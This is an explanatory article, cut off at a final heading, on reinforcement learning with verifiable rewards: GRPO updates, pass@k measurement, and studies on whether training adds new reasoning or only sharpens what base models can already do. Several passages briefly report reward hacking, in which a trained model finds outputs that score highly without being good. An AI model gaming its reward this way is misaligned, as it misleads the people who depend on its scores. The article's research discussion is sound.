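# The limits of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

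## How training on checkable answers works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer program can check. The model writes several answers to the same problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the right ones become more likely. Mathematics and programming suit the method best, since a program can compare a final number with an answer key or run code against tests. According to Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) were the first models to use the method successfully, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

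Training on checkable answers raises scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks, often by a lot, but it is less clear what the higher scores reflect. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts before training and 80% afterwards. It may have learned something new, or it may have become more consistent at something it could already do, and the benchmark score would be the same either way. Which explanation is right affects how far the method can go and what to expect from it on tasks where a program can't check the answers.

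### Before the reinforcement learning starts

A language model gets most of what it knows from pretraining. The training text arrives as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these single predictions, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write as

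$$p_\theta(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t}).$$

To produce text, a computer draws a token from the predicted distribution, appends it and repeats. The draw is random, so the same prompt yields different texts on different runs. The model also gives almost any text some probability, however small, so the claim that "the model could already do this" is vague without a stated number of tries.

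Researchers use "base model" to mean the model before the reinforcement learning they are studying. Sometimes this model has only been pretrained, but often it has also had several further rounds of training, occasionally including training to reason. This additional training changes what a comparison with the base model means.

### One training step

The algorithm draws a batch of problems and samples several complete outputs, or attempts, for each. Each training step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, for a total of 512 attempts.

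A verifier then scores every attempt. For mathematics, the prompt usually asks for the final answer in a fixed place, such as inside a box, and a few lines of code extract it. In Lambert's example, which asks for the sum of the primes below 20, the reward is 1 if the extracted answer equals 77, regardless of the reasoning above it. For code, the verifier runs unit tests, which check that a function returns the expected output for a known input. The most common rule gives 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise, though some set-ups give partial credit. Verifiers also exist for instructions that many different outputs can satisfy, such as a word limit.

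Next the algorithm turns rewards into scores that say how far to push each attempt up or down. The most common rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25. When each reward is either 1 or 0, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ for $k$ correct attempts out of $G$, which here gives $\sqrt{12}/8$, or 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm changes the weights to raise the probability of every token in the two correct attempts and lower that of every token in the other six. It then samples new attempts from the changed model and repeats the process.

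| Correct out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Score of each correct attempt | Score of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none exist | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none exist |

(Exact values depend on the implementation. *ThinkPrior* (2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight inside the square root and would turn +1.73 into +1.62.)

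A lone success gets the largest individual score, but its group doesn't necessarily produce the largest update. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the whole update from one problem equals the standard deviation times the difference between two average directions of change, one that would make the correct attempts more likely and one that would make the wrong attempts more likely. The standard deviation is largest, at 0.5, when the attempts are evenly split between correct and wrong. It is 0.331 for a group with one success and zero when all the attempts get the same result.

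When all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean, so every score is 0 and the reward gives the model nothing to learn from. The same happens when all eight succeed. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts in a group have the same result with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, which is close to 1 for hard problems. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives an example from a model with about one billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Under a bare prompt, the model answered correctly 0.08% of the time, so a group of eight failed entirely with probability 0.994, and a run of 6,400 groups would have contained about 40 with any signal. With a better prompt and unchanged weights, the model answered correctly 18.3% of the time, and 80% of groups carried signal. Much of the original failure had little to do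 with arithmetic. The model had produced the requested answer tags in 62.6% of its outputs, but many of those tags contained irrelevant text, such as a copy of the question.

Silent groups, in which every answer gets the same reward, are also common in realistic data. Bay and Yearick put their share at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch holds only problems with mixed results. This saves computation on the update, but the model still can't learn from a problem it hasn't solved.

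Training can still update the model when the rewards give no learning signal, because many recipes add a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference copy of the model. The drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two output distributions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this with 190 problems that a small mathematics model had got either always right or always wrong in 512 attempts. When the model was trained on these problems, the KL term dominated the update, which holds the model near its starting point and adds no new ability.

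Even in a mixed group, GRPO doesn't distinguish useful steps from useless ones within an attempt. The reward is usually an outcome reward, a single number for the whole attempt, and GRPO gives that number to every token. In a successful attempt of several thousand tokens, an unnecessary detour is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Working out which steps deserve credit is an old problem in reinforcement learning, called credit assignment, and plain RLVR handles it only by averaging over many attempts.

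### Where the method came from

Researchers rewarded language models for correct answers before the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" existed. Lambert lists the self-taught reasoner (STaR, 2022) and TRICE (2023), which used known answers to select or weight a model's written reasoning, and VinePPO, which used right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics.

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The standard algorithm at the time, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needed a second network, about the same size as the model, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO replaced that network with the average reward across a group of outputs for the same question. DeepSeek used groups of 64. The rewards came from a reward model that the company had trained on rule-based judgments of correctness, so this was not quite RLVR by the later definition.

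The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, November 2024), a fully open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert recalls that the team considered "RL with ground truth rewards", but answers to code and instruction-following tasks can be checked even when there is no single true answer. The verifier gives a fixed reward (10 in the paper) for a correct output and 0 otherwise, minus a KL penalty. The team started with a model that had already been through supervised and preference training, and trained it with PPO on roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and instruction-following. The gains were modest at 8 billion parameters, where the GSM8K score rose from 84.3 to 87.6 and the score on the harder MATH set rose from 42.0 to 43.7. At 70 billion parameters, GSM8K stayed at 93.5, which left little room for improvement.

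*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the method famous by showing its effect at scale on a model that had only been pretrained. During training, that model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and its average response grew much longer as it learned to check and revise its work. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning inside the prescribed tags. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in long runs, in which the model being trained finds outputs that score highly without being good.

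### What other kinds of training supply

*DeepSeekMath* provides a useful way to compare the alternative training methods. Each method raises or lowers the probability of some text, but the methods differ in who wrote the text and in what determines the direction and size of the change.

| Method | Who writes the text | What sets the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | People, or a curated collection | Always upward, equally for every example |
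| Distillation | A stronger model | Always upward, equally for every example |
| RLHF | The model in training | A reward model that has learned human preferences |
| RLVR | The model in training | A verifier |

In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates demonstrations. These can contain anything their writers know, including steps the model would never have produced, but Liu and colleagues point out that good demonstrations are expensive and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness seldom have one correct example to copy. Distillation uses the same procedure with another model's outputs as the demonstrations. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs, and they beat their ordinary instruction-tuned versions on reasoning. A jump in a distilled model's scores is therefore evidence about imitation, even when the teacher gained its own ability through RLVR.

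Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the observation that people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Annotators pick the better of two outputs, and a reward model learns to give each output a number $r$ such that the chance of preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r_a - r_b)})$. The language model then trains against those numbers. The advantage over RLVR is reach. A reward model can grade an explanation of opportunity cost, for which no answer key exists. The drawback is that the number is an estimate, and a model under enough pressure to raise it can exploit the estimate's errors. DeepSeek needed both signals for the finished R1. It used verifiers for reasoning and preference models for general requests, and confined the preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement stage because longer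 exposure risked reward hacking. (A more recent compromise, rubric rewards, has a language model mark an answer against a written list of criteria.)

The middle column of the table bears most directly on whether RLVR can teach anything new. A verifier only marks what the model has already written, so it can't introduce an unfamiliar idea the way a demonstration can. RLVR might still do more than reshuffle existing abilities, because the attempts at step 1,000 come from a model that 999 updates have already changed. Many small changes might eventually lead to outputs the original model would practically never have written. *DeepSeekMath* provides a little evidence that it matters which version of the model produces the attempts. It compares two runs that fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct attempts only, one using attempts from the initial model and the other using attempts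 from the current model. The two runs scored about the same early on, but the second later scored clearly higher. However, the comparison measured accuracy, which can rise without the model solving any problem that had been out of its reach.

### Counting attempts: pass@k

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model can sometimes solve a problem it usually gets wrong, so researchers give it many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems. With $k=1$, it is ordinary accuracy.

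The obvious way to measure it, drawing $k$ attempts and looking for a success, gives noisy results. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead drew a larger number $n$ of attempts per problem (200, for $k$ up to 100), counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

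The fraction is the share of all possible $k$-sized selections from the $n$ attempts that contain no correct attempt. With eight attempts and two successes, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. Averaged over repeated experiments, the estimator with the binomial coefficients gives the correct value. Plugging the observed success rate into $1-(1-\hat{p})^k$ gives 0.68 in this example, and that formula is biased because its average is too low for any $k$ above 1.

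A model can solve many more problems when it gets several attempts at each. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. The figures also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the outputs are. For one of the smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100, so comparing two models at one fixed temperature may favour either of them.

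In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k, a measure from code generation, to test how RLVR affects coverage, the set of problems a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. If training only raises the probability of correct answers the model could already produce, an effect known as sharpening, pass@1 should rise while pass@k at large $k$ stays the same. *DeepSeekMath* had already reported roughly that pattern with its learned reward. Training improved the answer chosen by majority vote over the attempts, but not pass@k. Yue and colleagues reported that base models even overtook their trained versions at large $k$.

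Pass@k can overstate a model's ability in mathematics, where the verifier checks only the final answer. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 0.64 probability of guessing the correct answer to any given problem at least once in 1,024 tries. Language models don't guess uniformly, and no one suggests that guessing explains everything, but the larger $k$ is, the more important it becomes to read the reasoning behind a correct answer, as Yue and colleagues did for a sample of hard problems. This is less of a problem for code, since a random program almost never passes a decent set of tests.

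### Four things "new knowledge" can mean

Much of the disagreement about RLVR comes from people using one phrase for different achievements, which call for different tests.

The simplest thing this training might add to a model is a new fact, such as the year of a treaty. The model can learn a fact from a verifier only by guessing it and having the guess marked correct. That could work for a yes-or-no question, where half of all blind guesses succeed, but not for a long name the model never produces. A natural test is to ask the model recall questions before and after training. *Tülu 3* provides early evidence from PopQA, a test of factual recall, on which the 8-billion-parameter model scored 29.3 before RLVR and 29.1 after. Since the training problems were about mathematics and following instructions, this shows only that the model didn't learn facts as a by-product.

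A new elementary skill is an operation the model couldn't perform at all before reinforcement learning, such as a rule for transforming strings of letters that appears nowhere in its training text. Ordinary benchmarks are poor evidence that a skill is new, because nobody can confirm that it is absent from a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens. The evidence has to come from controlled training, in which experimenters choose what the model learns beforehand or invent the operation themselves.

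A model may know two operations but never have applied one to the result of the other. Researchers can test whether RLVR teaches such new combinations through controlled training, by teaching the model the individual operations and holding back the combinations for the test. Most of what people call creative problem-solving in mathematics plausibly consists of such combinations, so a positive result would matter a good deal even if RLVR never taught a new operation.

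The last case is a solution that the model could already produce, but too rarely for it to appear in practice. Chen and colleagues give an example problem that Codex solved with probability 0.005. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success is 39% in 100 attempts and above 99% in 1,000. If training made the model solve this problem every time, the improvement would look the same on a benchmark with one try per problem as learning the solution from nothing. Pass@k at large $k$ distinguishes the two.

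Repeated attempts only partly distinguish problems a model can't solve from ones it rarely solves. A model with a true success rate of one in a thousand on a problem will still fail all of 1,000 attempts more than a third of the time. New combinations of steps are also hard to distinguish from rare solutions, since a model that gets each of four steps right 30% of the time, independently, completes the chain in 0.8% of its attempts. The distinction loses most of its meaning when the number of samples is astronomically large, because Yue and colleagues concede that even tokens drawn uniformly at random would then eventually produce a correct solution. They base their conclusion on numbers of attempts that people can actually run, 128 or 1,024. Someone who counts raising a solution's probability from one in a million to one in two as learning can accept every number they report and still reject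 that conclusion.

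## Sampling comparisons between trained models and their base models

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A in 30% of its attempts and B in 5%. After training, the model solves A in 95% of its attempts and B in none. Pass@1, the accuracy with a single attempt, rises from 17.5% to 47.5%. With 64 attempts at each problem, though, the base model solves A almost certainly and B 96% of the time, so its pass@64 is about 98%. The trained model's pass@64 is 50%, and more attempts can't raise it because the model never solves B.

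| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.5% | 47.3% | 52.9% | 77.8% | 98.1% |
| Trained model | 47.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at the fifth attempt. The trained model is therefore the better choice for a single attempt, but the base model is better when there are 64 attempts and a verifier to pick out the correct one. The example also suggests how training could remove the model's ability to solve B without ever penalizing correct solutions to it. In groups of eight attempts at B, the base model would fail all eight two-thirds of the time, and those groups give no learning signal to offset any effect on B of the updates from A.

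### The crossover

Yue and colleagues looked for this crossing in published pairs of models. For mathematics, the base models had only been pretrained, and included Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 at 8 billion. Other groups had produced the trained version of each, mostly with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems and a reward for correct answers only. For code and for geometry problems with pictures, the base models had also been instruction-tuned, and one of the coding base models had already learned to reason by distillation from R1. In the mathematics comparisons, both models in a pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt.

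The trained models led at $k=1$ on every mathematics benchmark. As $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and passed them. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$, or roughly 24 problems. Two models with strong AIME results, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models and still fell behind. Code and visual reasoning followed the same pattern. Compared with its base model, the trained 7-billion-parameter model had more Minerva problems that it solved nearly every time, but also more that it never solved. The base model also solved nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model solved.

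Lucky guesses could produce such a crossing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base and trained models each solved 25 such problems. At least one attempt contained valid reasoning for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 out of 6 for the base model, leaving aside one solution that skipped too many steps to judge, and 4 out of 6 for the trained model. These samples are tiny, especially for AIME, but they give no sign that the base model depended more on luck than the trained model did.

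The crossing concerns which problems a model solves. To find out whether the trained model's reasoning was new, Yue and colleagues measured how well the base model predicted it, using perplexity. If the base model gives the $T$ tokens of an answer the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_T$, each based on the problem and the tokens before it, the answer's perplexity is

$$\left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T}\right)^{1/T}.$$

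A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means that its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens. For two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had perplexities under the base model in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, which suggests that the base model was especially likely to write answers like them.

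This supports sharpening, but it is weak evidence that every reasoning path was already in the base model. It covers only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide a rare decisive step. If one token in a 1,000-token answer had a probability of one in a million, it would raise the perplexity by only about 1.4% but make the whole answer a million times less likely.

A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1's written reasoning scored clearly higher than its base model at every $k$, while the reinforcement-trained version of the same base model did not. A larger $k$ therefore doesn't automatically favour the base model, and training can increase coverage. However, the distilled model had R1's solutions to learn from, so the two trained models differed in the information available to them as well as in training method.

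Yue and colleagues also tried to eliminate the crossing. They trained models with six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, and measured the gap between each trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256. On held-out problems of the same kind, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six, so the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly. A KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, it improved a little but still trailed the base model, so reduced randomness doesn't explain the whole loss.

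### Requiring the reasoning to be correct

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) argues that pass@k credits base models with problems they haven't really solved. It proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of $K$ attempts has both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought, the reasoning written before the answer. There were hundreds of thousands of solutions, too many to read, so Wen, Liu and colleagues used a judge model with 8 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, and checked some of its verdicts by hand.

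They applied the measure to DAPO-32B and its pretrained base, a pair on which Yue and colleagues had found a crossing. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model instead stayed ahead for every $K$ up to 1,024. If the judge assessed the reasoning correctly, training had increased the number of problems the model could solve with sound reasoning, rather than only raising the odds of a correct final answer.

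The judge's mistakes could favor either model. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of flawed solutions has about a 63% chance of accepting at least one in a set of 100 flawed solutions. Such errors should help the model that reaches more right answers by bad reasoning. According to Wen and colleagues, that is the base model, so leniency can't easily explain the trained model's lead. But they define correct reasoning as accurate and complete, so an overly strict judge would fail a base model that gets the idea but leaves out steps. Part of the trained model's lead could then come from writing out its steps more fully.

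Coding problems avoid the dispute over lucky guesses, which hardly matter there, but the evidence is mixed. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook trained models on three coding benchmarks as the number of attempts grew. Wen and colleagues cite another group whose trained model kept its lead up to 1,024 attempts, with a persistent gap on a newer edition of LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems.

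### Longer training, and a count of gains and losses

Another objection is that most experiments stop too early. Liu, Diao and colleagues raised it in *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by distillation from R1 and trained it for much longer than usual. From time to time they replaced the frozen reference copy in the KL penalty so that the penalty wouldn't hold the model near its starting point. They reported that some problems became solvable only after this training, particularly where the base model was weak. They suggested that earlier studies had kept to one domain, such as mathematics, and ended before real exploration could begin.

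Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested ProRL and several other models question by question. Their author list includes four people who worked on ProRL, among them its first author. A question counts as gained if only the trained model solved it at least once, and as lost if only the base model did. They allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts for most mathematics problems and between 1,024 and 16,384 for other tasks, which included logic puzzles, science, code and factual questions. (The small OLMo model in the last row got 256 attempts, on mathematics only.)

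| Trained model | Parameters | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 | 1.5 billion | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL, version 2 | 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
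| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row. Some of this turnover is chance, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may well miss it on a second run. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and ProRL's 36 gains and 163 losses are far too uneven to be explained that way. The difference between Phi-4-reasoning-plus's 16 gains and 23 losses could easily be chance.

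ProRL did add some solutions. Of version 2's 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits Liu and colleagues' view that a weak starting point leaves more room to improve. On three families of puzzles, including one version of graph colouring, version 1 kept its lead over the base model up to the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues plotted. On other puzzles, ProRL's lead with one attempt did not reflect a new skill, because the base model caught up or overtook it when given more attempts. On a harder graph-colouring task, ProRL was right in 96% of single attempts and its base model in 12%, but both solved everything with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%.

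Very large sampling budgets make lucky guesses more of a concern in mathematics. A program guessing at random would hit any given AIME answer at least once in 8,192 tries with 99.97% probability. Wu and colleagues report that ProRL's base model solved 93.3% of the AIME 2024 problems at that budget and ProRL solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30. They also found that training concentrated the models' final answers on fewer values. A model that spreads its answers widely is more likely to hit the correct one by chance, so some of the mathematics questions "lost" in training may be ones the base model never properly solved.

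Wu and colleagues addressed one weakness of the earlier distillation result by training two copies of the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same problems, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with DAPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model had the higher pass@1, at 40.8% against 36.0% for the supervised model. With 256 attempts, the supervised model reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.2%. Supervised training maintained or raised coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO lowered it on four and raised it on AIME 2024 and 2025 by one or two problems each.

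They also tracked a DAPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model across checkpoints. On a set of olympiad problems, the model had gained 13 and lost 22 by step 30, and by step 300 it had gained 5 and lost 61. Coverage shrank as training continued, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that it grows with enough training. But 300 steps is short compared with the 3,000 in ProRL's second version, which used measures meant to keep the model exploring.

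### Adding a little help from a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues reported much larger gains in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026), using a method that addresses the problems on which every attempt fails. They sampled 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed before its first success. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher's written solutions to 20 problems, 10 that it could barely solve and 10 that were slightly too hard for it. Next, they trained it with ordinary GRPO on problems that were hard but solvable for the model. They repeated this cycle three times.

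Curriculum training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five base models and three mathematics benchmarks, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had failed in all 256 attempts. The number of unsolved problems fell by only 188, which implies that the trained models also failed about 38 problems that the base models had solved.

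The teacher's solutions are demonstrations, so this result isn't a counterexample to the claim about RLVR alone. It suggests that a few demonstrations may be enough to start learning where the verifier gives no signal. But the main comparison includes only the base model, ordinary RLVR and the full curriculum, so it doesn't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from the effect of choosing better practice problems.

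The starting scores also raise doubts. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to judge reasoning, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt here and 16.7% with 256, which is implausibly low for a model already trained to reason at length. A token limit may have cut its answers off, in which case some of the gain would come from learning to finish in time. The problem counts also don't quite match the benchmark scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores imply 53 unsolved problems, but the count is 86.

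### Finishing on time, being right more often, and solving something new

Every published score depends on a token limit, and an answer that hits the limit counts as wrong whatever it contains. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, preprint, October 2026) measured how much of the gain from training comes from more answers finishing within the limit. The study covers 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained from base models that already reasoned at length. For each pair of trained and base models, Yang sampled eight attempts per problem in mathematics, where the models had trained, and in physics, where most had trained very little.

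The method starts from a simple identity:

$$\text{pass@}1 = (\text{share of attempts that finish}) \times (\text{accuracy of finished attempts}).$$

Take a base model that finishes 60% of its attempts and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%, and a trained version that finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 54%. Yang's formula attributes 0.30 × 0.60, or 18 points, to finishing and 0.60 × 0.10, or 6 points, to reliability. (The 3 points that depend on both changes go to finishing by convention.)

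A third component, reach, measures new solutions. It is the trained model's score on problems where the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the base model's score on problems where the trained model did the same. The subtraction matters because either model will often fail all eight attempts at a problem it can sometimes solve.

At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, where the base models often ran out of tokens, finishing more attempts accounted for 82% of the trained models' change in score. Most of that advantage disappeared when the base models could write more. On one set of problems where the trained models had done better at the 4,000-token limit (0.68 against 0.44), the base models scored 0.80 with 64,000 tokens. For the 16 trained models whose base already finished nearly every attempt at the token limit used in training, the gain in physics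 averaged 3.2 points and came almost entirely from greater reliability. In both cases, the trained model made better use of reasoning the base model could already produce.

Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. Yang then checked 144 cases in physics that looked like new solutions, where the trained model succeeded and the base model had failed all eight times:

- The first 121 came from runs with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. Given 56 more attempts, the base models solved 87 of them. Among the other 34, 22 no longer qualified when Yang sampled both models again, 9 differed only in the form of the answer, and 3 held up.
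- Another 23 came from runs at the models' own training limits. Yang read these without resampling, and 2 held up.

Stopping at eight attempts would have left 144 apparent discoveries, of which only 5 (3.5%) held up with more attempts, so results at a small $k$ are unreliable.

The low figure for reach depends partly on the definition. If the base model never solved a problem but ran out of tokens on at least one of its eight attempts, Yang counts the trained model's success as a change in behaviour rather than as reach. Such problems supplied about a tenth of the gain for most models and a third for those whose base often hit the limit. With 64,000 tokens, the base models solved fewer than half of those the trained models had solved. Counting them as unsolved would raise the reach of ProRL's second version to 6.7 points at its 8,000-token training limit, but no other model's reach would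 exceed about 2 points. The same version of ProRL also produced two of the five confirmed solutions, so it remains the best candidate for training that adds something the base model lacked. Yang replies that the base model's own attempts contained the deciding step in 56 of the 57 out-of-token problems where language models reading the solutions could identify one. No human checked that particular search.

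Two of the 20 models had trained with hints or partial solutions in their prompts, a milder form of the guidance from Cai and colleagues' teacher. Their reach on a harder physics set was the highest, but still at most 1.8 points. The two models also trained on largely the same problems, which may also explain their lead.

### Where the lost solutions go

For most mathematics problems, nobody can list all the valid solutions, so a model's failure to find one is hard to interpret. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24, one solution starts with 4 × 7 and another with 4 × 9. A program can find every solution, so Zhou and Li could measure the share that a model found in 320 attempts. They took a pretrained 3-billion-parameter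 model, trained it with PPO and tested it at intervals.

| Stage of training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The conclusion depends on the starting point. Compared with step 50, the final model found 67% fewer solutions. Compared with the original base model, it solved more problems at $k=256$ and found slightly more solutions, the reverse of Yue and colleagues' pattern. Fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs were in a valid format, so much of the early improvement probably came from learning to present an answer. That is why Zhou and Li measure the narrowing from step 50. (Their text describes the rise in pass@1 from there as more than fiftyfold, but the scores in their table show less than a sixfold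 increase.)

They then asked whether the model could no longer carry out the missing solutions or had only stopped starting them. They measured, token by token, how much less likely valid solutions became between an early checkpoint and the last one. The drop was 16 times larger before the first arithmetic operation than after it. They also gave the model an opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let it continue. At step 275, this raised how often it completed a solution of the chosen type from 1.8% to 21.2%. Some of that increase is expected, because a correct opening settles one of the puzzle's two or three operations. But the same kind of opening led to a solution only 11.3% of the time at step 50, so the model had become better at finishing these solutions even as it became less likely to start them.

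In the clearest case, the model used 28 types of opening at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied those openings, the final model completed 52.9% of them, about as many as at step 50. A sampling comparison would have counted these solutions as lost, even though the model could still complete them when given the opening.

Asking the model to try a different method barely helped. Replacing some of its later layers with a blend of their step-275 and step-50 weights raised the share of solutions found by 37%, with no loss of accuracy. This makes sense if openings become less likely because the model rarely samples them and so is rarely rewarded for them, as several theorems about the crossover also predict.

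A similar narrowing occurs at the start of solutions to ordinary mathematics problems. On one GSM8K problem about baking cookies, a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct attempts. After RLVR it did so in none of 64, and usually set up an equation instead. A model that stops using one method can still solve the problem in all 64 attempts. Across six benchmarks, this model's pass@64 rose only from 75.4% to 76.0% after RLVR, while the variety of its written solutions fell by almost half.

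The narrowing also depends on the training that precedes RLVR. Zhou and Li examined OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model that went through supervised fine-tuning and preference training first. Its final RLVR stage raised pass@1 from 50.8% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%, and the solutions stayed nearly as varied as before. However, 64 attempts may be too few for the curves to cross.

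### Larger models

These comparisons need the weights of both the base and the trained model, which the makers of most frontier systems keep private. Reinforcement learning is also expensive, and Wen and colleagues note that most research has therefore used models of at most 32 billion parameters. The results come from small open models trained with far less computing power than the leading commercial systems. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model from a large enough training run would outperform its base model at every $k$.

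The limited evidence on scale is inconclusive. Across 16 of Yang's models, the number of training steps had almost no relation to how many new problems a model reliably solved. Larger models mostly had greater reach in physics, between +0.9 and +1.3 points for four of the five models above 4 billion parameters, compared with −0.7 to +0.7 for the smaller ones. But for six of the nine problems that only the 32-billion-parameter model solved reliably, the difference was only in how the answer was written. When Yang used a more lenient judge of answers, that model's reach fell from 1.3 points to 0.4.

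## What theory says the reward can and cannot teach

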